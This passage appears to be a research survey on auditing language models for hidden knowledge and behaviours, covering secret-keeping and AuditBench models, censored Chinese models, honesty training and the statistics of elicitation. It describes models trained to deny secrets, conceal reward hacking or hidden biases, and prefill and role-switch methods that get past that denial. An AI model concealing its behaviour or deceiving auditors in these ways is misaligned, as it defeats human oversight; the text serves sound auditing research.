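| Direct | The model's completion of a begun sentence | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Direct | The model's version of the user's next message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
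| Direct | Internal states, best of four ways of reading them | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Ordinary | The reply only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary | Internal states, best of four ways of reading them | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |

The auditor learned almost nothing from direct questions, but uncovered two of the three secrets nearly every time by starting a sentence for the model to finish or by having the model write the user's turn. Neither method needs access to the weights. However, the auditor must be able to write part of the model's reply or have the model continue the user's turn, and many commercial services don't allow this.

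### Why a begun sentence or a change of speaker works

Denial training shows a model how an assistant replies when someone asks for the secret, and nearly all of those replies decline from the first words. If the auditor writes the start of the reply so that it already commits to disclosing the secret, the reply is past the point where the model was trained to decline, and the secret is the most probable continuation.

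Another way to avoid the denial is to have the model write the user's next message. The idea comes from earlier auditing work, which suggested that a model learns secrecy as part of the assistant's role. Nothing in the training data teaches the model to keep the secret when it writes as the user, so the restriction may not apply there.

The word models are an exception because their training suppressed one particular English word, no matter who is speaking. Asking for the word in another language made both methods work noticeably better, which fits this explanation.

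Earlier work on the same game shows that the preceding conversation strongly affects whether a model reveals its secret word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models, each with a different secret word. The models never revealed the word in response to plain questions. When given the start of a sentence to complete, they produced it in 2.0% of attempts at the beginning of a conversation and in 57.5% after three turns of the game. Giving hints presumably makes the model retrieve the word, which makes it more likely to use the word when completing the sentence.

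A second language model could also guess the word from the hints alone. It was right 54.5% of the time, and at least once in ten attempts for 19 of the 20 models. Someone playing the game therefore has little need for special methods. According to the paper on the three secret-keeping models, a person or a capable model might likewise uncover their secrets in a conversation longer than the single exchange its auditor saw.

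### Looking for the secret in internal states

A model that uses a secret has to represent it somewhere, even if its replies never mention it. An auditor can look for it with the logit lens, which converts the hidden state from a middle layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In a model whose secret word was "smile", Cywiński and colleagues found that "smile" became highly probable at around layers 30 to 37 while the model was giving hints, although it never wrote the word. The auditor can also read descriptions of the most active sparse autoencoder features.

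These readings helped most when the model was doing a task that needed the secret. In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, the readings raised the auditor's success rate at identifying the secret word from 42.1% to 85.1% on ordinary prompts, but barely helped on direct ones. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the word, so the word may not appear in its internal states. An auditor therefore has good reason to record those states while the model writes a letter from Drovania rather than while it declines to name the capital.

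The table slightly overstates how well the internal-state methods work, since no single reading was best for every secret, and an auditor who does not yet know the secret cannot be sure which reading to trust. Feature descriptions worked best for identifying the user's gender, but on the encoded instruction with ordinary prompts they scored 19.9, below the 23.7 that the auditor got from the reply alone.

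Later methods do better on the hard case. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The trained model named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Having the model under study complete a sentence already begun for it still worked far better on the instruction.

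Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can reveal even more. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searched two layout tokens that open each of the assistant's turns for internal states that appeared only after fine-tuning. In 12 of 21 word models, the hidden word was the closest word to one of these states, and in 17 it was among the four closest. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turned differences between the two models' internal states into sentences. In two larger model families, these sentences mentioned guessing or secrecy for every word model tested, so an auditor would know what kind of thing to look for even without the word.

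A failure to find anything is harder to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is about fine-tuned readers that develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor should test a reader on known secrets of the same kind before treating its failure to find a secret as evidence that there is none.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours

Three kinds of secret are a narrow basis for choosing a method, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The auditor therefore has to identify a habit of the model's rather than a fact it knows.

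Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it, and the other half from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers used an automated system to draw out confessions and a language model to rewrite them as replies that reveal nothing. In the milder form of denial training, the model learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In the stricter form, it also learned to avoid the original confessions.

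The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten predictions. A run counted as a success if any prediction described the behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Simply making the sampling methods from the earlier study available did not help (34.5–35.0%), partly because the agent used them badly or not at all. They became useful when a second model wrote many varied inputs for them and returned all the results:

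- continuing plain text that has no chat layout: 58.0%
- writing the user's turn: 53.2%
- completing a begun reply: 51.6%

Most of the improvement came from the document-trained models. On those with the milder denial training, plain text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs, probably because it resembles the documents that taught the behaviour. On models trained on demonstrations and given the stricter denial training, the tools succeeded in an average of only 22.2% of runs. Nine of the 12 tools did worse there than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

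The auditing agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic staff through chat, but it usually did with a tool that had the model write users' messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained on demonstrations, both with the milder denial training.

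Reading internal states raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but slightly lowered it on models with the stricter denial training. The worst tool was a steering vector for honesty, which lowered success to 22.3% overall. The steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and these misled the agent.

That verdict may apply more to the particular tool than to steering in general. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) built a different honesty vector and applied it more selectively. On the document-trained models, this method reached success rates of about 83–91%, compared with 35–39% for the original tool and 42–44% without steering. The paper did not test it on the models trained on demonstrations, where most tools fail.

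### Models that may not know what they are denying

In the hardest AuditBench models, denial training may hide little that a question could have brought out. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, point out that the models trained on documents readily described their behaviour before the denial training, while those trained on demonstrations rarely did. The demonstration-trained models show the behaviour but apparently lack a description of it, much like the models in the previous section that could not name their own trigger.

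Their experiment separates knowledge of a behaviour from the tendency to hide it. They collected replies that document-trained models with the milder denial training gave to everyday requests, then trained fresh copies of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate those replies. They asked both groups about their behaviour under three increasingly insistent system prompts. The original models admitted the behaviour in about 4%, 7% and 22% of replies, and the copies in 16%, 40% and 65%. The copies' figures are the best from any point in their training, though the researchers report that the result does not depend on this choice.

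For some behaviours, confessions rose early in the copy's training and then declined, as if the copy had learned the behaviour first and the denial later. Copies of a model with no hidden behaviour confessed to most of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, so the method was not simply producing false confessions. The method worked much less well on models with the stricter denial training. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that this training damaged the models' access to their own behaviour rather than only teaching them to deny it.

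### Chinese models that withhold political facts

Some concealment occurs outside the laboratory. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open models from Chinese developers that refuse, evade or give false answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that they hold more knowledge than their usual answers show.

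The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 subjects, chose those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and tested on 90 of them. They took the correct answers, more than 1,500 separate facts, from GPT-4.1 mini and had another model verify them. A grader rated every reply from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0. The table compares ordinary questioning with two of the best methods.

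| Model | Ordinary question | Continuing plain text without chat layout | After 16 worked examples on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 62.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 82.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 | 50.5 |

The gains for the largest models are remarkable, given that neither method supplies the missing facts. Plain text completion takes the model out of the assistant role, in which its developers presumably trained it to avoid these subjects. Among the worked examples, truthful answers to general-knowledge questions worked well, but even unrelated chat improved the results, so a long conversation may itself weaken the censorship.

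Having the model write the user's turn worked best on the secret-keeping models, but here it lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 42.8 to 37.9. The model usually finished the user's message and then answered it as the assistant, with the censorship intact. Having it continue a reply that was already begun helped moderately, raising the score to 53.4.

No method removed all the falsehoods. Plain text completion reduced the share of Qwen3-32B's replies that contradicted at least one fact from 36.6% to 16.9%. Some of the remaining contradictions may be ordinary mistakes, because a small model lacks some of GPT-4.1 mini's knowledge.

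The models were much better at recognising false answers than at avoiding them. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own replies as if another model had written them, it distinguished truthful replies from untruthful ones with 86.3% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. GPT-4.1 mini reached 91.8%. An auditor can use this method without knowing the right answers.

### Training a model to be more honest

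If training can teach a model to deny what it knows, further training might undo that. Wang and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested this in five settings. In two, either a harmful request or an assigned role put pressure on the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 to answer falsely. The other three used models fine-tuned to hide something: an encoded instruction, an ability to solve maths problems that is hidden unless a password is present, and a habit of exploiting flaws in the program that scores a model's replies during training.

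They had to decide when a wrong answer was dishonest. For the harmful requests and the password, they used only questions that the model answered correctly at least 75% of the time without the pressure, and counted it as honest on a question if

accuracy under pressure ≥ accuracy without pressure − 0.2

On average, the models were honest in 27% of cases. The best fine-tuning method raised this to 52%. It used examples of an assistant admitting to harmful instructions or earlier lies, none of them related to the five tests. Adding a prompt that asks for honesty raised the rate to 65%. Steering, adding random noise to the models' internal states, and training a separate "honest" character all did worse than these simpler methods.

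Fine-tuning and prompting both scored below their averages on the model that exploits scoring flaws, with fine-tuning achieving only 36% and prompting 10%. This setting is the closest to a real audit, because the model has to report something about itself. Here, sampling four replies with an honesty prompt and looking for one good confession worked about as well as the best method did with a single reply.

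The models also judged whether quoted replies, including their own, contained falsehoods. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen truthful reply, so guessing gives 0.5. Without honesty training the models averaged 0.82, which suggests that learning to lie in their answers had not taught them to defend those lies when judging replies. The best honesty training and prompt raised the average to 0.88.

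Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to report its own errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Each time, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden aim, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep the aim secret. Afterwards they questioned it. They measured detection with

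F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of confessions that are true and recall is the share of hidden aims that the model confesses to. F1 rose from 0 to 0.98. Over the four tasks, the model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its aim, compared with none before the training.

These are impressive results for 770 short examples, but the hidden aim was in the prompt, so the model only had to report it. The experiment shows that training a model to admit small mistakes can also lead it to admit serious ones, but leaves open whether the same training would bring out a fact that exists only in the weights.

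Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) address that harder case in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single LoRA add-on that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. When attached to the 56 AuditBench models, the add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them. The auditing agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison, although Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for plain text completion.

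Another model had learned from documents about 52 flaws in scoring programs, and researchers had trained it to exploit most of them and to conceal this. It admitted to exploiting two of the flaws without the add-on and 16 with it, including one it had never been directly trained to exploit. It never stated the aim that connected them. Models trained on demonstrations also remain difficult. On smaller AuditBench models of this kind, *WaXup* (2026), a newer version of the method, raised the rate of correct self-descriptions by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the rate stayed below a quarter.

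### Do trained secret-keepers resemble other models that hide something?

These success rates come from models trained to hide a fact. They may not apply to models that come to hide one without anyone intending it, and researchers disagree about how much the two kinds of model differ.

Artificial secrets may be too easy to find. For an early draft of *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, the researchers trained the word and gender models on little besides their secrets, and reading internal states looked unrealistically effective on the word models. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking for such side effects in advance, for instance by testing whether a classifier can tell the fine-tuned model's written reasoning from the original's on ordinary maths problems. Ideally, the classifier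 should do no better than chance. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models, too, may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more gradually.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a second difficulty, a trade-off between how dependably a test model shows the behaviour and how plausibly that behaviour could arise in a developer's normal training. Most existing test models were designed for dependability over plausibility, because researchers can't measure a method's success unless they know there is something to find.

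Concealment in current test models is also shallow. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model reliably recognises an audit and adapts to it. A model that did might keep up its denial in every role, in which case changing the speaker would reveal nothing. But unlike the AuditBench models, it might not have been trained against specific auditing methods, which could make it easier to question.

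The censored models are the best evidence that some methods work outside the laboratory, since plain text completion succeeded on both them and AuditBench. But the user's-turn method failed on the censored models, which suggests that the ranking of methods does not carry over. No researcher built the censorship as a test, but developers did train the models to avoid these subjects, so even this case is evidence about deliberate concealment.

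## Telling recovered knowledge from guesses and invention

Most methods for bringing out a hidden fact give the model more chances to produce it, by rewording the question, sampling more answers, starting a sentence for the model to finish, or asking for a letter in which the fact could come up. These methods also give a model that never learned the fact more chances to produce it. When the expected answer appears, the prompt may have hinted at it, the model may have inferred it from other facts, or one of many attempts may have hit it by luck. The investigator may also have tried forty prompts and kept the one that worked. The answer looks the same in all of these cases, so the investigator has to design the test to tell them apart.

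### Hints and inferences

A question that takes a claim for granted is a strong hint to the model, even when the claim is false. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 25 facts, using five framings that each asserted a falsehood in a different way. When the question presupposed the falsehood, the model got 18 of the 25 facts wrong. In each of the other framings it got between one and four wrong, although the facts and the final question were the same. A true presupposition probably works just as well, so a fluent answer to "Why did the Drovanian government choose Pelsk?" doesn't prove that the model already knew about the choice.

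One way to measure a hint's effect is to test it alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, which uses a language model to describe internal states in words, did this with analogies. The researchers combined the states for three words, as in king − man + woman, and found that the description included the fourth word, "queen", 80–87% of the time. But "woman" might bring up "queen" on its own, so they also had the model describe the state for that word alone and kept only the analogies where the fourth word never appeared. The combined state still produced it in 77–82% of descriptions, so the hint explained little of the result. To test a prompt the same way, an investigator can remove the question, keep the suspicious detail and see whether the answer still appears.

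Inference is harder to rule out, since a model may give the expected answer only because it is plausible. Slocum and colleagues had this problem when they implanted false claims about events that happened after their model's pre-training, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The original model, which had not been trained on the documents used to implant the claims, often agreed with the false version too. The researchers had chosen surprising events and mostly implanted the claim that they never happened, which is also the most plausible guess for a model with no news of them.

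A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as the name Pelsk, from general knowledge. But a fine-tuned model might infer that Pelsk is the capital from documents that place the parliament and the embassies there. To check for this, a developer can train a second model on the same documents, leaving out those that state the fact. Someone checking whether a particular document had any effect needs to know whether the model learned the fact directly or inferred it, but someone removing dangerous knowledge should worry in either case.

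### Success by chance

If a guess is right with probability p, and n guesses are independent, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a secret with two possible values, such as whether the user is a man or a woman, ten guesses give

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

so "the model revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts" is worthless as evidence. For a secret word that the model picks blindly from a list of a thousand, fifty guesses give

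1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

That is much better, although an auditor who examines twenty models this way should still expect about one false success.

Counting how often the model is right is more informative. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) scores a model's knowledge of a fact as the average correctness of several sampled answers, and *HACK* (2025) sorts facts by whether a model gets all, some or none of six attempts right. Most facts in *HACK* fell into the "all" or "none" group, so the sorting is usually clear. But both papers treat a fact as unknown if the model never produces it, which is too strict for finding hidden knowledge.

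For multiple-choice tests there is a standard correction. If s is the share of right answers and c the share expected from guessing, the estimated share of facts that the model knows is

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers when questions have four options, but only 40% when they have two. The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or picks at random, but a model may be able to exclude some options.

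These calculations don't work if the guesses are not independent, for example because a model treats every user as a man by default. Researchers can detect this by testing more secrets, but not by drawing more samples. If ten models each hold a separate secret with two possible answers, blind guessing has only an 11/1024 chance, or about 1%, of getting nine or more right.

### What a control model adds

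The chance that a model guesses the right answer by luck is often unknown. A model asked to invent a secret word will favour some words over others, and nobody can say in advance how often it would invent a city called Pelsk. Researchers can measure this by giving the same prompt to a control model that was not trained on the secret and counting how often it gives the same answer.

Suppose an investigator suspects that a company trained its chatbot on the documents about Drovania, and puts the probability at 10%. The investigator has fine-tuned a model on those documents and kept a control. A certain prompt brings out "Pelsk" in 30% of samples from the fine-tuned model and 2% of samples from the control. The likelihood ratio says how much more often the answer appears when a model has learned the fact:

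0.30 / 0.02 = 15

The investigator now runs the prompt once on the company's chatbot, and it answers "Pelsk". To update the 10%, one converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back:

prior odds = 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9
new odds = 15 × 1/9 ≈ 1.67
new probability = 1.67 / (1 + 1.67) ≈ 0.63

One striking answer raised the probability from 10% to 63%, which is far from proof. If a second, independent sample also contains "Pelsk", the odds rise to 25 to 1 and the probability to 96%. A miss changes the probability much less. If the first sample had not contained the name, the ratio would have been 0.70/0.98, and the probability would have dropped only to about 7%.

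The control needs enough samples too. If "Pelsk" never appears in 50 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 6% (a rule of thumb for the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of samples). We then know only that the ratio is at least 5. It takes about 150 samples without a hit to show that the rate is below 2%.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* shows why one control rate may not fit every answer. When the researchers applied their method to models with a secret word, the descriptions included the model's own word in 38.4% of outputs. Most other models' words appeared in less than 2% (a ratio of at least 19), but "snow" appeared in up to 12.6% (a ratio of about 3). Finding "snow" in a description is therefore much weaker evidence that it is the secret word than finding a word that rarely appears for other models.

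The evidence also weakens if the auditor takes four outputs and counts a success when any of them names the word. If the outputs are independent, the three rates become 86%, 8% and 42%, and the ratios fall to about 11 and 2. The comparison is fair only if the control gets as many attempts as the model under test.

The original model, before fine-tuning, may be too cautious to serve as the only control. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the Ondari River. Models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact had lost much of the original's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Such a model might readily name a capital for any invented country, while the original replies that the country doesn't exist. Comparing the two would then partly measure willingness to answer. Adding a second control, fine-tuned on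 similar documents about something else, is safer.

Control questions can also measure how readily a model invents answers. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) paired 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, with 50 about real ones. It also included real places that sound invented, such as Vanuatu, to catch models that reject anything unfamiliar. If a model fine-tuned on Drovania also names a capital for Norlandia, its answer about Drovania deserves less trust.

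The same idea works for role-play. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) had models rate items while playing a person who knew little about them. Each real item had an invented twin with a similar name (psyllium husk became "Psyllyer humb"). The average rating was 3.37 for the twins, 3.89 for the real items and 5.51 when the model played an expert. The twins' ratings show how the character rates anything with a similar name, so only the 0.52 difference between the twins and the real items suggests knowledge that the character should not have had. The paper acknowledges that even this difference may include inferences from the name.

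### Prompts kept because they worked

An investigator who tries many prompts and reports the best one can find a success where there is no knowledge. If each of 20 prompts has a 5% chance of drawing the right answer from an ignorant model, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The same problem affects scores over many facts. Suppose an investigator has 40 facts and 20 prompts, and each prompt would bring out 10% of such facts in the long run. The investigator tests all the prompts on 20 of the facts, where the typical score is 2. There is a 59% chance that the best prompt scores 5 or more by luck. If the investigator reports that score uncorrected, the recovery rate will appear to be at least 25%. On the other 20 facts, the same prompt should bring out about 2.

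Investigators should therefore choose prompts on one half of the facts and score them on the other. The halves should not overlap in content, because a prompt that hints at one fact may also hint at a related fact in the other half. Investigators should also settle the rules before looking at the second half. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), for instance, includes a small test that used questions from a held-out half of the data. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses, and the results that would make them give up, before running anything.

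When there is only one fact to test, the investigator can keep the best prompt unchanged, draw fresh samples with it and discard the samples that led to its selection. This rules out a lucky sample, but the prompt may still hint at the answer. To check for a hint, the investigator can repeat the search on the control model, with the same number of prompts and the same freedom to revise them, and compare the best results from the two models. If the control model also produces "Pelsk" after twenty revisions, the answer probably came from the revisions.

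Slocum and colleagues report that, to make a model accept a false fact without training, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts, picked the most effective one on a single evaluation, and used it in all the other evaluations. This selection strengthens their argument, because a badly written prompt is unlikely to be why the prompted model tended to drop the claim when challenged.

Training a model to pass a test can inflate its score, much as selection can. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to accept any fact placed in its prompt, and measured this with a second model that checked each answer. After fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 facts, the model acted on unseen facts in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the check, and on some evaluations its scores came close to those of models trained on each fact separately.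 They warn that this reward makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned merely to satisfy the checker. To address this, they tested it on different kinds of questions and examined its internal states, where words such as "false" and "wrong" did not become more prominent.

### How often models guess

Models differ greatly in what they do when they don't know an answer, so hesitation is more informative in some models than in others. This matters when an auditor doesn't know the right answer and may be tempted to trust a model that answers without hesitation.

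Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures it with

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right, and gives the share of them where it offered a wrong answer instead of holding back. In the table, the last column applies the rate to an imagined set of obscure facts of which the model knows 10%. If h is the rate, and one ignores partially correct answers, the chance that a definite answer is right is

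0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × h)

| Model | Hallucination rate | Chance that a definite answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 74% |

An answer from GPT-5.6 Sol would hardly change the auditor's mind, because that model nearly always answers, but the same answer from Gemini 4 Argon would be good evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the OpenAI figures in September, before it removed questions that had become too easy, so they are not strictly comparable with the Gemini figures. The differences are far too large for that to matter much here.

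A model can know a lot and still have a high hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original test, which had 6,000 questions. Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025, mainly because it got so many answers right, but its hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Such a model is often worth asking, but you can tell almost nothing from its tone about whether it knows the answer.

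Hallucination rates also depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and then, within hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model at its highest effort setting. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis must be measuring very different things, so a rate quoted without its definition is of little use to an auditor.

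These rates also don't transfer directly to a fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning may change how readily it guesses. The auditor can measure that model's rate by asking it about things that don't exist.

Supporting detail is no more reliable than a confident tone as a sign of recovered knowledge. A model can invent facts in its reasoning that make a guess look like a memory. Sutradhar and Roger describe a model that defended a false claim from its prompt by making up authorities for it and dismissing the true fact as outdated.

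### Grading free-form and indirect answers

Grading even short free-form answers takes some judgement. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses a language model to grade answers to HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions. Grading a letter from a Drovanian clerk is much harder, because the grader has to decide what the letter implies.

Slocum and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to judge whether each reply fitted the implanted fact or the true one better, and they left out ambiguous replies. This is reasonable for comparing two beliefs, but it can make a fact look much more available than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 letters place the government in Pelsk, 5 place it elsewhere and 75 don't mention its location. The score is 80% if the grader leaves out those 75 letters and 20% if it counts them. Leaving out refusals has the same effect. On recent events, the original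 model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned one about a fifth of the time, and the scores covered only the remaining answers. Evaluators should report the score both with and without the omitted replies.

The grader also needs criteria for disqualifying an answer. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the prompt, the original model often went along with it but almost always said that it came from the prompt. A grader that read only the conclusion would have given the model credit, so their grader also searched the reasoning for mentions of the prompt.

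A grader who hopes to find Pelsk in a letter is likely to find it, so grading should be blind. The evaluator shuffles replies from the fine-tuned model and the control together and removes anything that identifies the model before passing them to the grader. A blind grader still makes mistakes, but about equally often for both models. If the grader wrongly sees a reference to Pelsk in 5% of letters, the control will score about 5%, so a score of 6% for the fine-tuned model is little evidence that it knows about Pelsk.

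Hiding the expected answer from the grader also helps. The evaluator can list ten Drovanian cities and ask which one the writer of a letter lives in, with "can't tell" as a further option, instead of asking whether the letter suggests Pelsk. A grader who always picks a city at random will be right 10% of the time. The test of the secret-keeping models was stricter still, because the auditor had no list of possible secret words.

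Blinding can fail when fine-tuning leaves a recognisable style, for example if only one model writes like an encyclopedia. The second control, trained on similar documents about another subject, also helps here. Marks can depend heavily on the grader's interpretation, as they did in the projective tests of suicide risk, and having two graders mark the same replies shows how much they do.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* counted a reply as disputing a false premise only if it contained an explicit denial from a fixed list of phrases, and published the list with all the replies. A strict rule like this will miss some genuine cases, but it is easier to check than an impression because other people can see exactly what it counted.

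### Reciting a fact and relying on it

A model may learn a fact and state it without a hint, but still not use it. Slocum and colleagues studied this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible events, some were technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and some were blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

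The researchers used three tests of how deeply the model held each fact. They checked whether it used the fact in contexts only distantly related to it, as in the tasks about baking temperatures. To see whether the fact survived a challenge, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model's internal states for the fact resembled those for genuine knowledge.

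The table compares training on synthetic documents with the persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit directly changes selected weights so that, for instance, the model gives 450 °F instead of 350 °F as the best temperature for baking a cake.

| Method | Use in distant contexts | Resistance to challenge | Internal similarity to genuine knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | High, except for blatant falsehoods | Low | High on an ordinary probe, low on a stricter one |
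| AlphaEdit | Low | Low | Low |
| Synthetic documents | High, except for blatant falsehoods | High for most facts | High on an ordinary probe; on a stricter one, only for the most plausible facts |

AlphaEdit often implanted only part of a fact, so a model could repeat the new temperature but then use the old one when planning a bakery. The system prompt had the opposite weakness, as one would expect if the model was only acting as if the fact were true.

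The facts learned from documents were surprisingly stable. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer about six implanted facts, up to about 1,200 tokens, but the extra reasoning made almost no difference. The model reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Asking a model to double-check its answer is therefore a poor test of whether the answer is true, although future models may learn to question themselves better.

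A model can rely on a claim in one task and reject it in another. In the gravity example, the fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had kept its knowledge from pre-training, and the task determined which version of the law it used, so a plain question would have found only one.

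Role-play can produce a similar split. In one variant, the researchers trained the model on chats whose system prompt said that the facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer held the facts, even though it had been trained to state them throughout. By contrast, a disclaimer at the top of each document saying that its content was false had little effect except on blatant falsehoods. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that role-play and dependence on context remain possible after any such training, so researchers cannot assume that a model believes the facts they inserted.

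The training text affects how widely a model can use a fact, and direct questions don't reveal this. Slocum and colleagues compared models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description with models trained on 40,000 documents of many kinds. Both did about equally well on direct questions, but the models trained on varied documents were much better at using the fact elsewhere.

The marker that their recipe puts before each training document may also keep plain questions from bringing out facts the model learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) dropped both the marker and the ordinary web text mixed in with the documents, on the grounds that training with the marker ties the knowledge to a trigger and partly suppresses it when the trigger is missing. An investigator who knows that a model was trained this way should try adding the marker to prompts for both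 that model and the control model.

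## What an evaluation built on direct questions can show

A score on plain questions is the share of facts that a model states when asked for them directly. People who commission such scores often want to know something that even an accurate score may not show, such as whether the training worked, whether a dangerous fact is gone, or what a model is trying to do.

### Two hundred facts and three correct scores

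Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 200 facts about Drovania and tests each fact in three ways. The model gives 170 of the facts when it continues a training document cut off just before the fact, 90 when it can reason before answering, and 40 when it answers plain questions directly. A control model gets none right, so the correct answers aren't lucky guesses. For simplicity, the 40 facts are all among the 90, and the 90 are all among the 170. Real results don't always nest this way, since reasoning can also make a model miss a fact it would otherwise have stated.

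| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the trained facts does a user get by asking plainly? | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| How many of the encoded facts do plain questions bring out? | 40 / 170 | 24% |
| How many of the encoded facts can the model recall if it reasons first? | 90 / 170 | 53% |

A developer deciding whether the model is ready for customers who ask plain questions needs the 20% figure, because it makes no difference to a customer whether the model never stored a fact or can't retrieve it. A researcher who studies retrieval should leave out facts that the model may not hold, which gives 24% without reasoning and 53% with it. A journalist could therefore report that the same model "knows 20%" or "knows 53%" of the facts.

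It is unclear whether the model stored the other 30 facts. It may never have stored them, or the developer may have cut the wrong documents or drawn too few samples. If the model had stored all 30, the 24% would fall to 20% and the 53% to 45%. An accurate report would therefore give a range for each of these figures and put the share of facts encoded at "at least 85%".

By the same figures, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model has not encoded a fact. The model had encoded at least 85% of all the facts, and at least 130 of the 160 (81%) that it missed when asked plainly. A wrong answer after reasoning is only slightly stronger evidence, since the model had encoded at least 80 of the 110 facts (73%) that it missed that way.

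### Teaching facts and removing them

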